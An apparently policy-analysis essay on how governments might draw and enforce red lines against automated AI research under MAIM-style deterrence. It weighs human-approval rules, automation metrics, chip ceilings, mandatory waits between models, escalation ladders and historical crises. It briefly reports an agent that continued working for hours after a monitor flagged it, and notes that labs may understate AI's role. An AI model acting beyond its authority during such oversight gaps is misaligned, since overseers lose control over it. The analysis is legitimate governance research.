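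Agents can also act before anyone has time to decide. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The agent could keep working for nearly three hours, although nobody had given it more authority. Pistillo and colleagues describe such a gap as a temporary, unintentional handover.

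A foreign government could see almost none of this. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report to an American standards body, publicly or in confidence, but only the public reports would help Beijing. Spies might obtain a list of what AI agents may do without permission, but the list would not show whether the people who give permission read the requests they approve.

The scientists' line, read literally, would also rule out some harmless work. For example, an agent that rewrites code overnight to make a model run faster on the same chips has improved an AI system without approval. Even a careful list of decisions reserved for people could block a useful safeguard. Pistillo and colleagues mention shutting down agents or training runs as a decision that companies might put on such a list. If only people could order a shutdown, the monitor in OpenAI's incident could not have stopped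 the run on its own, even if the company had wanted it to.

### A measured share or speed

A government could instead set the line at a number, such as AI leading half of a laboratory's research or progress running at twice its old pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could supply one, and rates how easy each would be to collect and how sensitive the information is.

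| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low | Test set-up, or tests that have become too easy |
| Share of R&D spending that goes on computing | High | Moderate | Larger training runs, chip prices |
| Number of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market |
| How the company divides its computing | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand, more efficient models |
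| List of what agents may do unapproved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Staff who ignore the list |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff who understate AI's role |

Companies are most willing to publish test scores, which give a deterrer little evidence of how a laboratory works. They have the most reason to hide AI's role in high-stakes decisions, which is the most direct evidence of whether people are still in charge.

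Outsiders can estimate a few of the metrics. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with researcher numbers, which are partly visible on sites such as LinkedIn, and with the use of computing, which analysts can roughly infer from spending. Both are easy to misread. A company may hire more researchers as automation advances, because the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. Spending on computing, by contrast, can rise without any increase in automation. A laboratory that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else has a computing share of 60 per cent. If it spends another $600 million on a larger training run, the share rises to 75 per cent, even though AI has not taken over any more of the work.

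*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop whose participants, some from leading AI companies, agreed that explosive progress was possible but differed widely on how likely it was. In one scenario, progress accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside them. The report also warns that better data may not settle the disagreement, because people with different assumptions about AI research can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two rival governments would probably find it at least as hard to agree.

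Measured lines have one good defence against small steps, which is to compare every measurement with a fixed point in the past. Schelling's child got into the water because the parent compared each step with the one before. Suppose a laboratory speeds up by 10 per cent every quarter. A government that compares each quarter with the last never sees more than a 10 per cent change, so no quarter looks alarming. After two years the pace has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), which the government would see if it compared every quarter with the same starting point.

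Companies already use fixed baselines. Chan and colleagues quote an OpenAI threshold that measures the help researchers get from AI against their "2024 baseline", and an Anthropic definition that used the progress of 2018 to 2024. A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure against over time. METR has already struggled to measure how fast developers work without AI, because many no longer want to work without it, and by 2030 hardly anyone may remember how a researcher worked in 2024. The side that keeps the records can also change the baseline, as Anthropic did in July 2026, so a deterrer would need to choose and announce its own.

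A fixed baseline does not remove measurement error. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval keeps those proportions, its lower end passes 2 only when the estimate reaches about 2.5, and its upper end stays under 2 only while the estimate is below about 1.4. Between those values, the mover can cite the lower end to deny that its pace has doubled, and the deterrer can cite the upper end to insist that it has. If the estimate grew by 10 per cent a quarter, a laboratory would spend more than a year and a half in this disputed range. The mover would not need to hide its steps during that time if the two sides could not agree on how large they were.

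Chan and colleagues add that most of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. They also warn that when a single human task is holding research back, automating it could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measured share of work that is automated. A line based on that share is therefore least informative near full automation, where MAIM's proponents most need it. A line based on the speed of progress would register the jump, but it would do so late.

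A red line based on the speed of AI progress can also cause false alarms. Progress sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and a government with a line at doubled speed might have threatened sabotage over a better training method that people, not AI, had invented. A line based on the share of research work done by AI would mostly be triggered by AI that fixes bugs and tidies data. Either line would give companies a reason to report low numbers, though Chan and colleagues hope outside checks could partly correct this.

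### Chips and data centres

Abecassis would move the line much earlier. In MIRI's essay, he recommends deterrence that prevents advanced AI development altogether, for example through limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power anyone may concentrate in data centres.

His case rests on how hard it is to monitor a model's abilities. New models tend to improve at many things at once, so one built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developer didn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and its abilities can grow considerably after training. A foreign government has to guess at all this from a distance. A data centre, by contrast, needs land, a large power supply and many chips, and building one takes far longer than removing a few people from a company's approval process.

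A state can still get past a limit on chips in small steps. If the limit is 50,000 chips on one site, it can build four sites of 40,000 and link them. It can also add chips a few thousand at a time, the sort of tactic Delaney expected of the United States. A limit on chip factories is probably harder to get around, because very few firms can make the most advanced chips and a partly built factory can't produce any.

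The more serious problem is that the danger can grow while the number of chips stays the same. In the example from Anthropic's policy, better algorithms alone triple a model's effective training every year. At that rate, a laboratory limited to 100,000 chips would achieve as much after two years as it could have achieved with 900,000 at the start. To keep effective training constant, the limit would have to fall to about 33,000 chips after a year and 11,000 after two. If automated research speeds up the search for better algorithms, the limit would have to fall even faster.

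Two pieces of evidence suggest that the ceiling would still slow research. First, some algorithms show their full value only at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design with a small amount of computing power, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Researchers without many chips might never have noticed how good it was. Second, Pistillo and colleagues quote leading researchers who guess that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today. Neither piece of evidence shows that a ceiling would stop a laboratory from automating its research.

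Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same data centre can switch between answering customers' questions and running research agents. A line on computing would therefore hold back medical research and office software along with automated AI research, and Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The line would also come late for the United States and China, which already have very large data centres. If either country drew the line below what its rival already owns, it would be asking the rival to give something up, which Schelling considered harder than telling it not to start.

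### A compulsory wait

The newest proposal would limit how quickly one model can help build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes this speed limit among five principles for American legislation, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei said it may lengthen. Separately, it postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that safety and security staff may use the new model during the 14 days and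 that Anthropic regards its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A wait set in days is at least a definite answer to the complaint Leicht (2026) made two weeks earlier, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The idea is that a fixed delay matters more as everything else speeds up. If a laboratory takes 120 days to build each model and then has to wait 60, the cycle grows from 120 days to 180. If automation cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait stretches the cycle from 10 days to 70, and the laboratory completes about five cycles a year instead of 36.

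But the laboratory can carry on with its previous model during the wait. If that model does research at 80 per cent of the new one's speed, a 60-day wait loses only 12 days of progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In September Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is only about a third of a year. The result depends on one group's model of how AI research accelerates, but laboratories could also keep using their previous AI models in most other forecasting models, which would limit the delay there too.

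Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, Lifland expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement.

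A company could avoid a required wait by training models in small steps. Parekh says the proposed law would apply to a "significantly more capable" model. If that means 10 per cent better on some agreed scale, a company could release eight models in a row, each 9 per cent better than the last, and almost double its score without ever having to wait. The remedy is again a fixed baseline, in this case the last model that went through the wait. The rule also needs to define when training ends, because a company could keep training a model indefinitely while agents use an unfinished version of it. And if safety staff may use the model from the first day, people will argue about what counts as safety work, because making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher.

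A government can see from outside when a company releases a model, but not when the model finished training or who used it first. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Evaluators inside the company could check both, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, but a foreign government would have to trust their reports.

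The wait does the least damage of these lines when it catches a harmless model, because the laboratory loses little by putting the model to work two months late. For the same reason, it makes a poor trigger for sabotage. No state would bomb a data centre because a company had used its new model on day 50 instead of day 60. A wait also puts no limit on the automation share, so a laboratory with no human researchers could fully comply.

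### One laboratory under all four

In a hypothetical laboratory with Anthropic's figures from autumn 2026, AI leads 26 per cent of the research, and models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. People still authorise large training runs, and the laboratory waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next.

| Line | Has the laboratory crossed it? | What a foreign government could check |
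|---|---|---|
| People must authorise large training runs | No, if their approval is real | Almost nothing |
| AI leads half of the research | No, at 26 per cent | The company's own figure |
| Progress has doubled in speed | Disputed | A published estimate with much of the evidence removed |
| A ceiling on chips | Impossible to tell from these figures | Buildings, power supplies and purchases |
| A 60-day wait | Yes, by 46 days | Release dates, but not use inside the company |

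Whether the laboratory has crossed a line based on AI's share of the research depends on which work counts as AI's. If AI has to lead the work, the laboratory has just crossed a line set at a quarter. If AI only has to "collaborate" (AL3), its share is over 90 per cent, and the laboratory crossed a line set at half some time ago.

The laboratory has probably also crossed the layoff threshold of Clymer and colleagues, the point at which it would rather lose half its researchers than its AI. Losing half of an average staff halves the labour available for research, and giving up AI divides that labour by the labour speedup, so the laboratory crosses the threshold when the speedup exceeds 2. On Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of research takes a labour speedup of 5.3 if the computing power available for experiments grows no faster than before, and about 2.5 if it speeds up as much as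 the labour does. Both figures exceed 2, so the laboratory has crossed the threshold unless hiring explains much of its faster pace. Clymer and colleagues describe this condition as AI automating "most internal research and engineering", but people still lead about three-quarters of the work at this laboratory.

An absolute ceiling on chips might have held Anthropic back, but it would have failed as a warning signal. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration, so a foreign analyst who tracked only that compute would have seen nothing unusual while the pace of progress roughly doubled.

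### Clear lines and relevant ones

Chips and days are easy to count, but a government can learn little from them about how close a laboratory is to doing research without people. Human judgement and the speed of research are much more closely related to the danger, but two honest observers can disagree about both. A deterrer that draws a clear line poorly matched to the danger will sometimes threaten a harmless data centre and sometimes miss a dangerous laboratory that has stayed within the limit. If the line tracks the danger but nobody can measure it well, the mover can dispute every accusation, and a government will want more than an uncertain estimate before it risks a war.

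Inspection would ease this trade-off for some lines much more than for others. METR saw Anthropic's internal data and still could not settle whether the pace had doubled, because its estimate rested on imperfect test scores. An inspector could, however, look up whether an agent has permission to start a large training run, and planted proposals would give at least a rough idea of whether the people in charge are paying attention. A short list of decisions reserved for people is therefore the most promising line against small steps if there are inspectors, but without them a foreign government can observe little besides chips.

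## Graduated responses and deliberate ambiguity

A deterrer that cannot inspect its rival's laboratories will struggle to enforce any precise line on automated research, so it may do better not to draw one. Hendrycks and Khoja (September 2025) describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which a government can do through precise lines, deliberate ambiguity or continuing dialogue. If all of these fail, the government can respond mildly to an unwelcome step to signal that the rival has gone too far.

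Small steps towards a red line work when the side taking them knows roughly what it can do without provoking a response, and when the deterrer's only response is too drastic to use. Deliberate ambiguity could leave that side unsure what would provoke a response, and milder responses could give the deterrer options it is more willing to use.

### The power grid and the word "reasonable"

Hendrycks and Khoja give two examples of vague limits that work, one of which concerns cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that no rival wants to find out where the limit lies.

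The grid is a poor analogy for automated research. A national blackout would be sudden and obvious, and everyone would agree that it exceeded the limit, even if nobody knew exactly where the limit was. A laboratory may automate its research without any such event until the final handover, and perhaps not even then. The absence of blackouts is also weak evidence about smaller intrusions, which are the ones that matter for salami tactics. And rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as not wanting to start a war.

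The other example comes from law, where deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" still restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, is particularly fragile. This is a good point about small steps, because if a tax applies to firms with 50 or more employees, some owners will stop hiring at 49, but nobody can plan to stop just short of being unreasonable.

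But a loose legal standard works because a court hears the evidence and decides, and people can roughly predict its rulings from past ones. Washington and Beijing have no such court, so the deterrer would decide for itself whether its rival had been unreasonable, relying largely on its own spies, and the rival would have no duty to accept its judgment.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on dialogue for some of the clarification that courts provide for vague laws. They accept that a line can be too vague, and give a threshold of just "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as an example. But governments could start with a loose line and explain, case by case, how they would respond to particular developments. A comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests using both official talks and unofficial meetings of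 experts. The two governments might agree, for instance, that AI may review code but may not start the largest training runs unsupervised, and then discuss the next hard case.

Talks could also move the red line rather than clarify it. In Schelling's example, a child told to stay out of the water gets in by arguing one case at a time. Two governments that approve whatever their laboratories already do would move the line in the same way. To avoid this, they would have to settle the hard cases before the laboratories reached them, which could leave little time for diplomacy. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

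### Answering small steps cheaply

MAIM's proponents want states to prepare an escalation ladder, a range of responses from mild and covert to severe and open. In the slice model, the deterrer let each slice of 10 pass because it would have lost 30 by responding. If it can recover the slice and lose only 5 by responding, it is better off responding every time, and it doesn't have to guess what the mover will do next.

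A ladder of responses may also help a government show its will to act. MIRI's essay suggests that a deterrer could demonstrate its determination gradually until the mover took it seriously. The deterrer would then be taking small steps of its own, each too mild to justify major retaliation.

A milder response may not stop the mover for good, as the response costing 30 was meant to. In *Coercing Fluently*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2022) calls a threat "capable" only if carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than if it had never acted. If a step gains the mover 10 and the response takes back 4, the mover is still 6 ahead and has reason to take another step.

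The deterrer's total loss over ten steps therefore depends on what it gets for each 5 it spends.

| What each response achieves | Deterrer's total loss |
|---|---|
| Recovers the slice and stops the mover for good | 5 |
| Recovers the slice, but the mover tries again each time | 50 |
| Recovers half of the slice | 100 |
| Recovers a quarter of the slice | 125 |
| No response at all | 100 |

If the deterrer recovers only half of each slice, it ends up no better off than if it had done nothing. Even if it recovers every slice in full, a mover that loses little by trying can keep going, and after 20 attempts the deterrer has lost as much by responding as it was trying to protect.

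The tabletop exercises in MIRI's essay, where sabotage slowed AI projects without halting them, resemble the cases in which the mover carries on. Abecassis calls this a stable dynamic, in which each side tolerates the interference. A laboratory whose pace AI has doubled could lose a quarter of its working time and still move 1.5 times as fast as it did before AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question.

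Hendrycks and Khoja think mild responses would be worthwhile even against a rival that refused to stop. If a state threatens the riskiest methods most strongly, above all a recursion, its rival has a reason to choose safer ones. The rival would also have to spend some of its research money on protecting its projects. Both effects are plausible but much more modest than persuading the rival not to try.

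The mover's reaction to a mild response can also reveal what it wants. Suppose the deterrer is 10 per cent sure that the mover wants everything. A mover with limited aims would heed a warning four times out of five, and one that wants everything would never do so. If the mover ignores the first warning, the deterrer should be about 36 per cent sure, which is more than the 25 per cent that justified a severe response at the second slice. After two ignored warnings, it should be about 74 per cent sure.

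This works only if the mover recognises the warning. A laboratory that mistakes the response for an ordinary technical fault will carry on whatever its aims. If a mover with limited aims would heed the warning only one time in five, an ignored warning raises the deterrer's belief that the mover's aims are not limited from 10 per cent to just 12.

### Attribution, mistakes and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably tell who was behind an attack, partly because advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. This is right about denial, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that early responses act as messages, because a laboratory that doesn't know who interfered, or why, cannot tell which of its steps prompted the interference.

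Secrecy helps protect the deterrer from retaliation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, observes that credible threats of retaliation are hard to make against limited or deniable attacks. A state moving towards the red line would therefore find it difficult to deter the mildest responses. But the deterrer has to give up some of that protection if it wants its rival to understand the response. It could explain itself privately to the other government, though that would mean admitting what it had done.

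Unclear triggers could also lead a state to attack too soon. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, then his colleagues at RAND. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers also warns that a state might mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

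In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a government will find sabotage easier to order if it has already prepared for it and announced the policy. A ladder of graduated responses makes each mistake less harmful, but it probably makes mistakes more common. A deterrer that accepts a loss of 5 to prevent a loss of 10 comes out ahead on average even if nearly half of its alarms are false.

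The figure of 5 also assumes that the rival does not hit back. If one mild response in 20 set off a conflict in which the deterrer lost 200, the average loss from responding would be 15, and answering a slice of 10 would no longer be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the risk were below one in 40. Nobody knows the real odds, but Wildeford and Delaney give a reason to worry about them. A 2018 American review of nuclear policy declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja credit much the same vague threat with protecting the power grid. If it protects the grid, it may well protect American AI projects from China too, so ambiguity can help the mover as much as the deterrer.

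Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence would mean. Perhaps they will, but the risk of retaliation depends on how the sabotaged state sees it, and that state is the least likely to be persuaded.

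The mild responses on a ladder deter partly because severe ones could follow. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, the threat of severe responses is not believable, and a determined mover can put up with the mild ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on very large, expensive sites that would take considerable time and effort to protect. Both claims could be true, because the deterrer would need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple a country's AI industry but far fewer to delay its leading project.

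The mild responses could also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* says that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which it calls a "dangerously unstable situation". In the slice model, the deterrer would lose the response costing 5 and have only the one costing 30, so small steps would again go unanswered.

Two of the RAND critics nevertheless recommend making AI projects harder to disrupt. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr can accept losing the escalation ladder because he expects superintelligence to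 emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", none of which would give one country complete superiority. On that view, most small steps don't need a response. He allows that a single profound threshold would change his conclusion, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a recursion would be such a threshold.

Delaney, who wrote the April 2025 critique with Wildeford, makes a fuller case for a ladder in a later review. Delaney argues that China would probably begin with low-level action, which would show the United States where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. It could also make China's threats more believable, since its many "final warnings" have often come to nothing. Delaney puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent, the chance that it would then act at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then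 back down at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, Delaney's guesses give China about a 25 per cent chance of success, defined as slowing American AI development by at least six months, which is well short of stopping it.

### What the mover and the deterrer learn from silence

Ambiguity can stop a mover earlier than a precise line would. Suppose the mover gains 10 from a step that draws no response and loses 100 from one that does. If the deterrer announces that it will respond to the eighth step, the mover safely takes seven. If the deterrer announces nothing and the mover sees a 10 per cent chance of a response to any step, the first step offers an average gain of 9 against an average loss of 10, so the mover doesn't take it.

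The effect wears off if the deterrer never acts. Suppose the mover's 10 per cent estimate comes from thinking that the deterrer is equally likely to be bluffing or to be a government that responds to one step in five. After five steps without a response, the mover should put the chance of a response to the next one at about 5 per cent, and that step looks well worth taking. A cautious government would never have taken the first five. But companies that automate for commercial reasons might take them without considering the threat, and their government would notice that the deterrer had not responded.

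A vague line also makes it easier for the deterrer to do nothing. A government that has announced a precise limit must either respond when its rival crosses it or visibly go back on its word. If the limit is vague, officials who dread a confrontation can always conclude that the rival has not quite reached it. Anthropic could report that the pace of its research had "not yet" doubled even though it had a numerical threshold, and a government with no number would have even less to explain if it chose not to respond.

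Delaney's example of useful ambiguity is how NATO countries respond to Russian aircraft. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. This is likely right, but the ambiguity limits the scale of Russian incursions without preventing them.

### Vague and precise lines in past crises

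A commentary in The Hill credits President Eisenhower's deliberate ambiguity with deterring Mao Zedong from invading Taiwan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev from strangling West Berlin. Nobody can know what either leader would have done if the threat had been precise. China did not invade Taiwan, but it shelled Quemoy in 1958 and continued once its gunners saw that the American escort ships would stay offshore. Eisenhower's ambiguity may have deterred an invasion, but it let China test which smaller attacks it could get away with.

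The best-known red line to fail, President Obama's in Syria, was not especially clear, although people often take its failure as a warning against drawing clear ones. In August 2012 Obama said his calculus would change if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used, but he didn't say how many that was or what he would do. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times over the previous year, and it responded by promising military support to the opposition. That August the regime carried out a massive sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus.

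France had also promised to respond (Tertrais 2018, *Syria*), but neither country responded with force that year. Obama asked Congress for approval, then accepted a Russian-brokered deal under which Syria would surrender its chemical arsenal. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, leave open whether the American policy was wise but call its execution "bungled" and needlessly harmful to relations with France.

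Obama's warning was vague about how much use of chemical weapons would trigger a response, which suited both sides. Syria could start with small attacks, and Washington could treat them as falling short of what it had warned about. Fear of air strikes probably did help bring about the deal in which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. But Tertrais reports growing signs from late 2017 that attackers were using chlorine. Because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, a state can keep some capacity for small violations even after it gives up its declared weapons.

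The line clearly separated chemical weapons from others, but not everyone accepted that this difference mattered. Three months before the Ghouta attack, the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a research institute, published a commentary calling the distinction arbitrary, since conventional weapons had already killed more than 70,000 people in Syria. People who doubt that a line marks a real difference will be reluctant to fight over it. People would have the same doubt about a line drawn at automating the last few per cent of AI research, especially if progress had already doubled in speed.

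Russia's red lines in the war in Ukraine have been vague. Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, writes that Moscow has repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons if others crossed its lines, in language ambiguous enough to cause widespread fear. Western governments sent no troops to fight, but they gradually supplied heavier weapons, including tanks, longer-range missiles and fighter aircraft, often after months of hesitation over each. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, considers "red line" a bad metaphor because it implies that a state has defined limits to what it will accept. Russia's ambiguity seems to have slowed the West's small steps without stopping them, much as sabotage did in the tabletop exercises.

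President Kennedy combined the two approaches over Cuba. In September 1962 he named offensive ground-to-ground missiles among the things the Soviet Union must not place on the island, but said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if it did. The warning failed to deter Khrushchev, who had already decided to send the missiles. But once American aircraft had photographed them in October, Kennedy could hardly claim that they fell outside his warning. Because he had not committed to a particular response, he was free to begin with a naval blockade instead of an air strike.

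Salami tactics exploit doubt about what will trigger a response, but not doubt about how severe the response will be. A deterrer could therefore specify the act it forbids, such as letting AI start the largest training runs without human approval, and leave its response open. It would still need a way to detect the act, as Kennedy had with aerial photographs of the Soviet missile sites in Cuba.
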